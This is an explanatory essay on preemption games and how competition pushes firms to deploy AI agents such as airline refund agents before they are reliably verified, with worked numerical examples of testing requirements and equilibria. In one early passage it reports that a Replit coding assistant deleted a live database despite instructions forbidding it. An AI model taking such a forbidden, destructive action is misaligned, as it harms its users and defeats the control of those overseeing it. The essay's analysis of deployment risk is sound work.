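# Preemption games and the premature deployment of unreliable AI agents by firms

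## What it means to deploy an AI agent too early

A preemption game is a game-theory model in which two or more players each choose when to act. Waiting improves what a player has to offer, but whoever acts first takes the largest reward, so each player has a reason to act sooner than it would alone. Acting early to keep a rival from acting first is called preemption. Economists have long used these games to study races in research and development. Firms now face a similar choice about when to launch AI agents, because further testing would make an agent's errors rarer, but a competitor may be about to launch its own.

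An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. An airline might use one to handle refunds. The agent reads a passenger's message, finds the booking, checks the fare rules, works out what the airline owes and sends the money. Because no member of staff approves the payment first, staff can catch a mistake only after the money has gone.

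Up to three companies build and deploy such an agent, though one company may fill all three roles. The developer trains the underlying model, the vendor builds the refund agent on top of that model and sells it, and the deployer (the airline) uses it. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction between model providers, system providers and deployers, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*. They point out that the developer knows most about the model, while the vendor and the airline know more about how people will use it, and that no developer can foresee every problem that appears once an agent has a particular set of tools and customers. Airlines and vendors may also retrain the model on their own data, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe in *An Economy of AI Agents*, and the developer's test results may not hold for the altered version.

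In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that if an agent gets one task in ten wrong and nobody can predict which, people may still find it helpful when they check its work, but should not let it work alone. When they ran 15 models through simulated airline customer service, the most common rule violation was an incorrect charge or refund. They also describe how an AI assistant made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

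### What it costs to establish reliability

Reliability is how consistently an agent does a task correctly under the conditions in which a firm will use it. Verification is testing that gives the firm grounds to believe the agent is reliable enough for that use. Two calculations show why verification is expensive.

Suppose the refund agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a refund takes 20 steps, and one wrong step spoils it. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of a correct refund is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. To get 95% of refunds right, the agent could make only about one error in 390 steps.

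Multiplying the success rates of an agent's steps gives the chance that they all succeed if the steps are independent, but can give the wrong answer if they aren't. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) contains a two-step example in which each step succeeds half the time. Multiplication gives a one-in-four chance that both succeed. But if both steps depend on the same coin toss, the true chance is one in two when they need the same side and zero when they need opposite sides.

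Real agents can do better or worse than multiplying their success rates on single steps would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of linked requests to software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the gap comes from lenient grading, since the graders checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on. The rest probably arises because a model that copes with the start of a chain tends to cope with the rest of it.

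Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open models and found that doubling the number of steps in a task made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Rates measured on short tasks would therefore make an agent look more reliable on long ones than it is. Researchers have not agreed on how to correct for this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's risk of failure stays constant as a task proceeds, but concluded in 2026 that it probably declines. Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot determine which is true, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve as a declining risk.

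An agent can also succeed more often than the simple product implies if it notices and repairs its mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs and found that the first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. They studied only failures, so their figures don't show how often agents recover. Rolling an agent back to an earlier state is not a reliable fix, because the restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. The 36% is best read as a warning about long tasks, and the airline has to test whole refunds to learn how often the refund agent gets them right.

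The airline needs 2,995 trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the figure Kaur (2026) gives in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. For a rate below 1 in 100, the airline needs 299. Medicine has a shortcut for this calculation. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* operations, the risk may still be as high as 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged this rule on surgeons who reported no complications.

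If a person needs ten minutes to check each simulated refund, checking 2,995 of them takes about 500 hours. The agent must get every one right, because a single failure raises the requirement to roughly 4,700 trials. Even an agent that errs once in 10,000 refunds, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995. The airline also cannot simply restart the count after each failure, because with enough restarts a bad agent will eventually pass without any repairs.

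The trials must also be independent. Testers often write many variants of a few templates, and an agent that handles one variant will probably handle the others from the same template. With 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, Kaur's correction reduces 2,995 trials to the equivalent of about 880 independent ones.

The hardest condition to meet is that the tests resemble actual use. Kaur notes that unless something links the two, a test without failures does not limit the failure rate after deployment. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a vending machine run by an agent at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. After a poor first attempt, the company improved the system, and it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

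### Profit now or fewer errors later

While a firm tests an agent, it pays the testers, forgoes the savings the agent would bring, and may fall behind a rival. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, describe the decision as a choice between paying for more testing and deploying with some kinds of failure still undiscovered. They offer a stopping rule under which the firm tests until the chance that the next task brings a new kind of failure falls below a limit the firm chooses. Their statistical guarantee holds however often the firm checks its results during testing.

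Kaur ties that sort of choice to money. Suppose the airline thinks its agent is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 refunds or once in 2,000, and finds only the second rate acceptable. If deploying the worse agent would cost 100 times as much as a needless delay, the airline should require 9,204 trials without a failure. If a competitor then makes delay ten times as costly, the ratio falls to 10 and the requirement to 4,602 trials. At a ratio of 2, it is 1,386. The agent is the same in each case, and the airline is acting sensibly given its own costs.

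A firm deploys an AI agent prematurely if it does so before a stated benchmark date, and there are three candidates for that date. The stand-alone date is the one the firm would choose if no rival could deploy first. The joint-profit date maximizes the combined profit of the competing firms. The social date is best for society as a whole, including customers and bystanders.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart they can be. Airline A is testing a refund agent. Airline B, its only competitor, has none. Once deployed, the agent raises A's profit by $100,000 a month. Half of that comes from lower costs and half from passengers who switch from B, whose profit falls by $50,000 a month. Errors will cost A $2 million over the agent's life if A deploys it immediately, and every three months of testing halves that cost. Passengers lose as much from the errors as A does, and A never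 compensates them. For each launch date, the table adds the gains lost by waiting to the losses from errors.

| Month of deployment | Cost to A ($000) | Cost to A and B together ($000) | Cost to everyone ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 1,150 | 2,150 |
| 6 | **1,100** | 800 | 1,300 |
| 9 | 1,150 | **700** | 950 |
| 12 | 1,325 | 725 | **850** |
| 15 | 1,563 | 813 | 875 |

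A's stand-alone date is month 6. For the two airlines together, one's gain from passengers who switch is the other's loss, so waiting costs only $50,000 a month and the best date moves to month 9. Including the passengers' losses moves the best date to month 12. An airline that launches in month 6 is on time by the first benchmark, three months early by the second and six months early by the third. If A hears that B is building an agent and rushes its own out in month 3, it is early by all three benchmarks.

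The social date does not always come last. If errors in the example hurt only A, and passengers gained $150,000 a month from quicker refunds that A could not charge for, waiting would cost society $200,000 a month and the social date would be month 3. If fear of a rival then led A to launch in that month, A would earn less than its maximum profit, but the public would benefit.

The table leaves out discounting, which means valuing future money less than money today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1.1 million due in a year is worth $1 million now, and a $1 million legal claim due in five years counts as about $620,000. Theorists usually write the present value of a sum *X* due at time *t* as *X*e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the discount rate. If an agent's savings come at once and the lawsuits come years later, a firm that discounts heavily will deploy sooner.

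### Rivals, threats and waiting games

When each firm's best deployment date depends on the other's, the standard tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one per firm, such that no firm would gain by changing only its own plan. Suppose both airlines have agents in testing. Each earns $5 million if both wait for full testing and $3 million if both deploy early. If only one deploys early, it earns $6 million and the other earns $2 million. The early firm's extra profit is its first-mover advantage. Either airline could gain $1 million by deploying early while the other waits, so waiting together is not an equilibrium. The equilibrium is for both to deploy early, which leaves both worse off than if they had waited, an outcome known as a race to the bottom.

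If the lone early mover's profit falls from $6 million to $4 million, both airlines waiting becomes an equilibrium, because deploying ahead of the rival would cost an airline $1 million. Both deploying early is still an equilibrium, because an airline that expects its rival to deploy early earns $3 million by doing the same and only $2 million by waiting. When firms deploy early only because each expects the other to, they are in a fear-of-missing-out equilibrium. A believable assurance that the rival will wait is enough to make waiting worthwhile in this game, but not in the first, where deploying early earns an airline $1 million more whether or not its rival waits.

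It is hard for a firm to make its threats and promises believable. Suppose B threatens a ruinous price war if A deploys first. If A believes the threat, A waits, B never has to act, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But once A had deployed, a price war would only lose B money, so B would not start one. Game theorists rule out such bluffs by requiring subgame perfection, which means that each firm's plan must be its best choice from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if both firms follow their plans. The same requirement applies to promises. If everyone can see that an airline would profit from launching in month 7, no one will believe its promise to wait until month 12.

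Some contests over timing reward patience. Following the game theorists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) describe the preemption game and the war of attrition in *Clock Games* as essentially one game with opposite payoffs. The first to move earns most in a preemption game, and the last to move earns most in a war of attrition. Two vendors losing money in a market with room for one are in a war of attrition, since each stays in the hope that the other will quit. Airlines could face something similar if the first to deploy a refund agent makes its mistakes in public and the second can learn from them. Each would then rather let the other go first, and a useful agent might sit idle for longer than it should.

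## Adoption races when reliability improves on a known schedule

The simplest models of when to deploy an agent assume that every firm knows in advance how fast the technology will improve and that no firm can speed it up. This roughly fits an airline whose refund agent improves mainly because an AI developer releases better models, which rival airlines can also buy. Economists call the decision to deploy "adoption", and in most of their models a firm adopts once and cannot reverse the decision.

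Suppose two identical airlines each earn $4 million a year without an AI agent. An airline that deploys one alone earns $10 million a year, while its rival's profit drops to $2 million because passengers switch. Once both have deployed, each earns $5 million. Deploying *t* years from now costs $40e^(−0.4*t*) million, which is $40 million today, $26.8 million in one year and $12 million in three years. This cost includes the losses the airline expects from the agent's errors, and the airline cannot recover it. Both airlines discount future money at 10% a year, so earning $4 million a year forever is worth $40 million today.

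If deploying now would cost *K*, waiting saves 0.4*K* a year because the cost is falling and another 0.1*K* a year because later spending is discounted. The airline should therefore wait until this total saving, 0.5*K* a year, equals the yearly profit it gives up by waiting, which happens when the cost has fallen to twice that profit. The first airline to deploy gains $6 million a year (10 instead of 4), so its best date is when the cost reaches $12 million, in year 3.0. The second gains only $3 million a year (5 instead of 2) and should wait until the cost is $6 million, in year 4.7.

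### When firms commit to their dates

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied two firms that face this trade-off between forgone profit and a falling cost. Each firm chooses its adoption date at the start and keeps to it whatever the other does. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, notes that this is equivalent to assuming neither firm ever learns that the other has adopted.

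In the example's equilibrium, one airline deploys in year 3.0 and the other in year 4.7. The first earns $44.4 million and the second $40.1 million in today's money. The airlines are identical, but they deploy at different times because an agent is worth less to an airline whose rival already has one. Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, found that identical firms also adopt at different times when there are more than two of them, even in the limit of infinitely many.

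Airline B would like to be first, but it does not deploy a day before airline A because A is committed to deploying in year 3.0 whatever B does. Going a day earlier would give B only one day alone in the market. After that, both airlines would have agents and both would have paid $12 million, leaving each with $38.5 million. B does better by waiting until year 4.7.

An airline would be in this position if it had signed a contract that fixed its changeover date and made changing it ruinously expensive. Most firms, however, can bring forward or delay a launch after seeing what a competitor has done.

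### When firms watch each other

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let each firm see its rival's move and respond. An airline that has lost the race now waits until year 4.7, when deploying second is most profitable, instead of deploying on its original date. The winner therefore has the market to itself for longer, which gives each airline a reason to compete to be first.

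To solve the game, start with the second airline. If its rival deploys before year 4.7, it follows in year 4.7. If its rival deploys later than that, it follows at once. Both airlines' profits then depend only on the date *t* of the first deployment. For dates up to year 4.7, they are, in millions of dollars:

- first airline: 8.9 + 60e^(−0.1*t*) − 40e^(−0.5*t*)
- second airline: 54.9 − 20e^(−0.1*t*)

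The first formula adds up $4 million a year until *t*, $10 million a year from *t* until year 4.7 and $5 million a year after that, then subtracts the cost of deploying. The second is the same except that it uses $2 million instead of $10 million. The table gives the results in today's money.

| Year of first deployment | First airline's profit ($m) | Second airline's profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9 | 34.9 |
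| 0.65 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| 1 | 38.9 | 36.8 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 38.6 |
| 3.0 | **44.4** | 40.1 |
| 4.7 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 7.5 | 43.8 | 43.8 |

Suppose A plans to deploy in year 3.0. B can deploy a day earlier and earn almost $44.4 million instead of $40.1 million. A can foresee this and would rather deploy a day before B, and the same reasoning applies to every date on which the first airline earns more than the second. The reasoning stops applying at about year 0.65, where the two profits are equal. Before then, an airline would rather let its rival go first. In equilibrium, one airline deploys in year 0.65 and the other in year 4.7, and each earns $36.2 million. The threat of preemption eliminates the advantage of being first, a result Fudenberg and Tirole called rent equalization.

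The airline that goes first pays $31 million to deploy, compared with the $12 million it would have paid on its stand-alone date in year 3.0. If most of that cost comes from errors, the airline accepts about two and a half times as much damage to launch 2.4 years sooner. Each airline also ends up with less than the $40 million it would have earned if nobody had invented the agent. The model leaves out passengers' gains and losses.

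If both airlines waited until year 7.5 and deployed together, each would earn $43.8 million. That is the best common date because deploying together raises each airline's profit by only $1 million a year, and the cost does not fall to $2 million until then. (Their combined profit would be higher still if only one airline ever deployed and compensated the other.) But an airline that expects its rival to wait until year 7.5 can earn $44.4 million, or $0.6 million more, by deploying in year 3.0. This incentive starts a race that costs each airline $7.6 million.

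Both airlines are willing to deploy in year 0.65, so it is less obvious why only one does. If both deployed at once, each would earn just $20 million. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, examined versions of the game in which firms can act only at fixed intervals, such as monthly board meetings, and then progressively shortened the intervals. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm deploys with a probability that depends on how much it gains from being first and how much it loses if both deploy at once. If the airlines reached year 2 without deploying, each would deploy with probability 0.48 at each opportunity, and the chance that they eventually deployed at the same time would be about one in three. In year 0.65 there is nothing to gain from being first, so the chance of simultaneous deployment falls to zero. As the intervals shrink, the equilibrium approaches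 the one Fudenberg and Tirole described, so their result doesn't depend on the unrealistic assumption that firms can react instantly.

### When both firms can afford to wait

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that the race can disappear if the gain from preemption is small enough. Suppose a lone airline earns $8 million a year instead of $10 million. Its best date for going first is now year 4.0, which would bring it $42.7 million. Since waiting for a joint launch in year 7.5 still brings $43.8 million, neither airline has a reason to go first. Launching slightly before year 7.5 doesn't help either, because the rival would follow immediately. Any joint launch date between about year 5 and year 7.5 is an equilibrium.

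The race also remains an equilibrium, driven by fear of missing out. If each airline expects the other to rush, one of them deploys in year 1.7 and each earns $38.1 million. Fudenberg and Tirole thought that firms would settle on the outcome that is best for both, but the model does not guarantee this. Steg found further equilibria between the two, in which the firms plan a late joint launch but each thinks there is a small chance that the other will deploy at any moment. Both firms earn less when this suspicion covers more of the waiting period.

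In the example, late joint deployment can be sustained as long as an airline deploying alone would earn less than about $9.4 million a year. An airline should therefore estimate how much extra profit it would earn as the only one with an agent, and for how long. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, notes that firms are more likely to be able to wait when a follower would respond quickly. If the vendor would sell the same agent to a competitor the following month, an airline may gain little by deploying first.

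Both versions of the example assume that each airline deploys only once, but a firm can upgrade an agent many times. *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (Riordan and Salant, 1994) models two firms that compete on price and can adopt repeatedly as a technology improves. The same firm makes every adoption, always just in time to forestall its rival, and earns nothing overall. This result may not hold if the firms compete in another way, such as by choosing how much to produce. Still, the prospect of later upgrades may not reduce the pressure to deploy early, because an airline may have to win each round to keep its lead.

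### More than two firms

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, show that adding competitors can delay the first launch rather than hasten it. In their model, the cost of entering a market falls over time, as in the airlines' case, but a firm's earnings before it enters don't depend on how many others are already there.

Solving their numerical examples for the entry dates shows how this works. A firm alone in the market earns 440 a year, and each of two firms earns 300. With only two competitors, the first enters in year 10.1 and the second in year 13.0. Suppose a third competitor is added, and each firm will earn only 150 once all three are in. No firm wants to be third, so they compete harder to be second, which brings the second entry forward to year 11.0. To have any time alone, a firm would have to enter even earlier and pay more, and a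 short period of earning 440 instead of 300 wouldn't justify the extra cost. The first two firms therefore enter together in year 11.0, almost a year later than the first entry with two competitors, and the third enters in year 15.9.

The result depends on how profits fall as firms enter. If two firms in the market earned 240 each instead of 300, being second would be less attractive and time as the only firm would be more valuable. The first two firms would then enter separately, in years 10.5 and 12.4. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) studies a related model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. It finds that adding competitors beyond the second never makes the first entry earlier, and that every entry except the first comes earlier than is best for society.

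These models suit vendors better than airlines. A start-up that has yet to sell its first refund agent earns nothing from that market however many competitors it has, but an airline without an agent loses passengers each time a rival deploys one. The difference matters because Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler can extend rent equalization to any number of firms only if waiting firms' profits stay constant. Fudenberg and Tirole had shown that rent equalization can fail with three or more firms when those profits change.

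For a vendor, the number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to how soon the first of them will launch. How much worse it is to launch third than second matters more. A buyer should also be careful about what it infers from a burst of launches. Several vendors might release agents in the same month because they have all learned that the agents are reliable, or because they are copying each other. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model, vendors launch together without any new information.

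The firm that launches first may not be the one best placed to do so. With two unequal firms, the more efficient one goes first, but *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2012) gives an example with three firms in which the most efficient does not. Even two firms can produce a bad outcome if better technology is on the way. In *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players* (Smirnov and Wait, 2018), a firm that expects its rival to preempt it may enter even earlier, with an inferior technology, to block the rival. For example, an airline might deploy an agent built on the current model to block a rival, although both know that a much more reliable one is due in six months.

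### When it pays to go second

So far the airlines have known that the agent will work. In Hoppe's model, a new technology may raise profits or be worthless, and neither firm knows which until one adopts it. The second firm then adopts only if the technology worked for the first. If success is likely enough, the firms race as before. Below a certain probability, both prefer to go second, and the race becomes a waiting game.

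In the airline example, going second is more profitable than going first at every date once the chance of success falls below about two-thirds. At 65%, the first airline in Hoppe's equilibrium deploys in about year 8.6 and expects to earn $42.2 million, while its rival expects $42.4 million. When the agent was certain to work, each earned $36.2 million. The riskier agent leaves both airlines better off because it ends the race to deploy first. Hoppe notes that a slight fall in the probability of success can raise both firms' profits sharply.

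Hendricks finds that the firms can also wait too long when a technology may be either good or bad, because each hopes the other will take the risk.

The argument holds only if the second firm can see how the first firm's agent performs. Passengers and journalists will notice an agent that sends thousands of people the wrong refund, but a competitor may never hear of one that overpays by 2%, and would then learn little by waiting. The second firm must also be able to catch up before the first has won over its customers.

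A firm may also profit from waiting if it can launch a better product than the first firm did. In *Better Late than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) studied firms whose products improve until launch. In some cases the firms race. In others, one firm launches a basic version on the date that suits it best, while the other keeps developing and later earns more with a superior version. Dutta and colleagues call this a maturation equilibrium and argue that it arises when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality.

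Later work undercuts their example. Hoppe reports that she and Ulrich Lehmann-Grube reanalyzed it and found that it always produces a race if improving quality costs nothing. A second-mover advantage appears only when development is expensive enough. If this result carries over to agents, a firm should expect a race when further testing takes time but little money. Its rivals are more likely to hold back when testing is expensive.

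Payoffs can also rise and fall more than once, for instance when a firm can use today's technology or wait for the next. In *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, Smirnov and Wait (2013) worked out every equilibrium in which two identical firms in such markets do not randomize. When profits change smoothly over time, a first launch after the start of the game must meet two conditions. Going second must be at least as profitable as going first on that date, or the rival would launch first. Going first must also be more profitable than on any earlier date, or the leader would already have moved. In the airlines' table, the race date of year 0.65 meets both conditions, and so does every earlier date, but on those dates the leader would profit more by waiting a little longer. Year 7.5 fails the second condition because leading in year 3.0 is more profitable.

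Several equilibria may be possible, some with a race and some with a second-mover advantage, so a firm cannot rule out a race just because following looks more profitable. *Preemption with a second-mover advantage* (Smirnov and Wait, 2021) shows that preemption can occur between unequal firms even though both would do better as the follower at every date.

### Doubts about the rival

Preemption also weakens if a firm is unsure whether its rival can go first. Hendricks supposes that some firms are innovators and others are imitators, which can copy an agent but cannot introduce one. Each firm knows only its own type.

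An airline deploys in year 0.65 only because it expects its rival to deploy a moment later if it waits. That expectation can fail if there is a small chance that each airline is an imitator. If A is supposed to deploy in year 0.65 and doesn't, B concludes that A cannot, and decides that it can safely wait until year 3.0. But A may have held back to create that impression. In equilibrium, innovators wait for a while and then deploy at random moments up to year 3.0, and the longer a firm goes without deploying, the more it looks like an imitator.

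Hendricks shows how long uncertainty about a rival can delay deployment. Suppose that as the first launch moves later, from the race date to the stand-alone date, profits rise linearly at rate *a* for the leader and *b* for the follower. If *q* is the probability that the rival is an imitator, the share of that interval during which nobody deploys is *q*^((*a*−*b*)/*a*). If *a* is only 25% larger than *b*, a 1% chance that the rival is an imitator is enough for the firms to wait for 40% of the interval. If *a* is five times *b*, the same chance makes them wait for only 2.5% of it.

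The airlines are closer to the second case. Around year 0.65, the leader's profit rises almost five times as fast as the follower's, so postponing the launch greatly increases the advantage of going first. Under Hendricks's equations and the airlines' profit curves, a 10% doubt moves the earliest possible launch only from year 0.65 to about year 0.8 and raises an innovator's expected profit from $36.2 million to $37.7 million. A 50% doubt moves it to about year 1.4 and raises expected profit to $41.3 million. Hendricks is right that even an arbitrarily small doubt prevents firms from wasting all the gains from waiting, but in a market like this one a small doubt preserves very little of them.

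Such doubts are plausible for agents because an outsider can rarely tell whether a competitor has the engineers, clean booking data and access to payment systems that a refund agent needs. An airline that announces how close its agent is to completion may please investors, but it also removes its rival's doubt, which made it easier for both airlines to wait.

### Secret progress

A firm may know that its rival can build an agent without knowing how much progress the rival has made. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose innovations improve in random jumps that the rival can't see. Either firm can stop developing its innovation and launch it at any time. Each sets a minimum quality and launches as soon as its innovation reaches it.

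The minimum reliability a firm requires before launching falls over time. At the start, the firm knows that its rival has had no time to make progress, so it can wait for a good product. Later, the rival has probably improved and may need only one more lucky advance to launch. An airline might begin by insisting on no more than one error in 1,000 refunds and, after a year without news of its competitor, settle for one in 300. Nothing about the agent or the passengers has changed to justify the lower standard. A firm could guard against this by writing down its threshold before testing starts and requiring a separate justification for any later reduction.

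If both firms could see each other's progress, they would launch sooner. Each would know when its rival was close to launching and try to launch first, and the rival would anticipate this and lower its own standard. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that the firms would drop at once to the low standard that they approach only gradually when progress is secret. Leaks and boastful press releases could therefore hasten the launch of unready agents.

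Firms can still launch too early when they keep their progress secret. Hopenhayn and Squintani compared the competing firms with a single planner who sees both innovations and maximizes the firms' joint profit. When the loser's profit does not depend on how good the winner's product is, the competitors always launch at a lower quality than the planner would accept. In the more general case, this is certain only late in the race.

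A bigger reward can lead firms to wait longer. Hopenhayn and Squintani found this effect with stronger patent rights, which let an innovator keep more of the value it creates. Stronger rights raise the value of the current version but also the value of a better one, and the second effect can dominate when research is expensive relative to bringing the product to market.

A rival's silence is reassuring in Hendricks's model, because a firm that has not moved is more likely to be unable to move, but alarming in Hopenhayn and Squintani's, because a firm that has been working for longer is more likely to be nearly finished. An airline that has heard nothing should therefore first find out whether its competitor has a team and a vendor in place. If the competitor has neither, the airline can probably keep testing. If the airline knows the competitor is running trials, each quiet month will increase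 the pressure to deploy.

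## How much testing firms do when a rival may move first

A firm rarely knows at first how reliable its agent is. If it can find out by testing, rather than only from the first deployment as in Hoppe's model, it must decide how confident to be before launching, knowing that a rival may launch with less confidence.

*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models how long firms test when a rival may launch first. Several firms consider the same project, which is either good for all of them or bad for all. Each runs its own tests, which take time but no money. A test can show that a project is bad but never that it is good, so a firm grows more confident the longer it tests without finding a failure. A firm that finds one gives up. Launching costs a fixed sum that the firm cannot recover, and only the first firm to launch can earn anything.

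Suppose two airlines are testing the same vendor's refund agent, and each initially sees a 50% chance that the agent is good. Launching costs $8 million. The first airline to launch earns $10 million if the agent is good and nothing if it is bad. A bad agent fails at a rate of 0.5 times a month in each airline's tests, so each airline has a 39% chance of exposing it in a month of testing. Both airlines discount future money at 5% a month, a high rate that discourages waiting.

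### Why the race leaves no profit

The first airline to launch gains $2 million if the agent is good and loses $8 million if the agent is bad, so the airline breaks even on average when it is 80% confident that the agent is good.

Assume for now that each airline hears at once of any failure the other finds. With *n* airlines testing and a failure rate of *λ*, a bad agent gets through *t* months of tests with probability e^(−*λnt*). If *p*₀ is the initial probability that the agent is good, Bayes' rule gives the airlines' confidence after *t* months without a failure:

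*p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)e^(−*λnt*))

The airlines launch when this reaches *I*, here 0.8, which is the cost of launching as a share of the prize. For two airlines, that happens when e^(−*t*) falls to 0.25, after about 1.4 months.

The airlines don't wait longer because each would gain by launching just before the other. Suppose both planned to launch after two months, when they would be 88% confident. A launch would then bring an expected profit of about $0.8 million, and each airline would have an even chance of being first. By launching a day earlier, an airline could secure almost all of that expected profit. The other airline can work this out too, so the planned date keeps getting earlier until a launch has no expected profit. In Fudenberg and Tirole's race, preemption pushed the leader's profit down to the follower's. Here the follower earns nothing, so the leader's expected profit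 falls to zero.

An airline with no rival would choose *t* to maximize e^(−*rt*)[*p*₀(1 − *I*) − (1 − *p*₀)*I*e^(−*λt*)], where *r* is the discount rate. The table compares its choice with the outcome of the race and with what the two airlines would do if they pooled their results and agreed on a date for a single launch.

| | Months of testing | Confidence at launch | Share of bad agents launched | Expected profit |
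|---|---|---|---|---|
| One airline with no rival | 7.6 | 98% | 2.3% | $620,000 |
| Two airlines that cooperate | 4.4 | 99% | 1.2% | $760,000 in total |
| Two rivals | 1.4 | 80% | 25% | 0 |

The rivals launch about six months earlier than the lone airline would, and three months earlier than the date that would maximize their joint profit. They also deploy a bad agent about ten times as often as the lone airline would.

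With more competitors, airlines would launch sooner but at no greater risk. Four airlines would launch after only 0.7 months, but they would still be 80% confident because they would have four sets of tests to learn from. Patience wouldn't change when two rivals launch. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the lone airline would test for 10.6 months, while the two rivals would still launch after 1.4 months.

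### The winner's curse

Firms do not usually tell competitors that their tests have failed. If airline B does not disclose its failures, airline A cannot tell whether B is still testing or has found a fault and given up. Being first is then evidence that the agent may be unreliable, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

Suppose both airlines plan to launch in month 4 unless their own tests find a failure. If A's tests have found none by then, those results alone make A 88% confident that the agent is good. If the agent is good, B will try to launch at the same moment and will beat A half the time. If the agent is bad, there is an 86% chance that B has already dropped out. A is therefore more likely to launch first when the agent is bad, so if it does launch first, it should be only 80% confident that the agent is good.

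A could avoid the problem by launching a day earlier, when B's silence would not yet be informative, but B could do the same, so no fixed pair of launch dates is an equilibrium. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that the firms instead choose their dates at random, starting from the date when a firm could launch on the strength of its own tests and break even. In the example, neither airline launches before about 2.8 months, and each has a 50% chance of planning to wait until month 4 or later.

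Each airline now learns only from its own tests and has to allow for what its rival may have found. Both test for at least twice as long as they did when failures were public, but an airline that launches is still only 80% confident in its agent after making that allowance. Its expected profit is still zero, and a bad agent still has a 25% chance of reaching passengers. A long testing period is therefore weak evidence that a competitive industry has tested enough.

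In the earlier models, a rival's silence suggested that it either could not launch or was about to. If both firms are testing the same agent, silence may also mean that the rival has found a problem with it.

### When firms skip testing

A firm may not see its rival's launch in time to react. An airline, for example, commits to a launch when it signs contracts and retrains staff, perhaps months before passengers notice. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, studies two firms that cannot see each other's test results or launches. Each firm can launch, abandon the project or pay for more testing.

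The firms' behavior depends on how optimistic they are at the start. Fairly pessimistic firms test for a while and then launch at a random moment. At first they have much to learn and little reason to fear a rival, but as clean results accumulate, each firm becomes more worried that the other is about to launch. If the firms are even more pessimistic, one may drop out immediately and leave the other to test. Fairly optimistic firms may not test at all, and Bai finds that this can happen even when testing is free.

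A variant of the airline example shows how. Both airlines now start out 90% confident, and if both launch at once they split the $10 million but each pays the full $8 million. In one equilibrium, each airline launches immediately with probability 2/9 and otherwise drops the project. Suppose A tests instead, and its tests prove that the agent is good. There is a 2/9 chance that B has already launched, in which case A would lose $8 million by following, and a 7/9 chance that A would gain $2 million. On average A would lose about $0.2 million by launching, so even perfect test results would be worthless to it. Even when testing is free, a firm that tests risks being beaten while the tests run.

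### Reputation as a brake

In the analysis so far, a firm that launches a bad agent loses only the cost of launching, but it may also lose its customers' trust. *Competition and Errors in Breaking News* (Shahanaghi, 2022) models news outlets that are each trying to confirm the same story and can publish before they do. Readers cannot see whether an outlet has confirmed its story, but they understand its incentives, and the outlet's audience depends on how likely readers think it is to have checked. An outlet that publishes a false story incurs a penalty later.

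The same reasoning applies to a vendor that sells its agent as verified, even if it has no competitor. Suppose a launch that buyers fully trust is worth $10 million, and a bad agent would do $6 million of damage to the vendor's reputation. With full trust, the vendor would gain $4 million even from a bad agent, so it would be tempted to launch without verifying. Buyers expect this, and their trust falls to 60%, where the gain from launching a bad agent equals the damage to the vendor's reputation. The vendor would be better off if it could commit to verifying, since it would then earn $10 million from a good agent instead of $6 million.

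A penalty of $10 million or more would deter a lone vendor from launching an unverified agent, but it may not deter a vendor with a rival. Suppose the penalty is $15 million and there are two equally able vendors, of which only the first to launch earns anything. If *p* is the chance that the agent is good, a vendor that waits for confirmation can expect $5*p* million, because its rival will confirm a good agent first half the time. If buyers trusted it, a vendor that launched immediately could expect 10 − 15(1 − *p*) million. This is more than it would get by waiting whenever *p* is above 50%, so each vendor will sometimes launch an unverified agent while it is that optimistic. A penalty of $40 million raises the threshold only to 86%.

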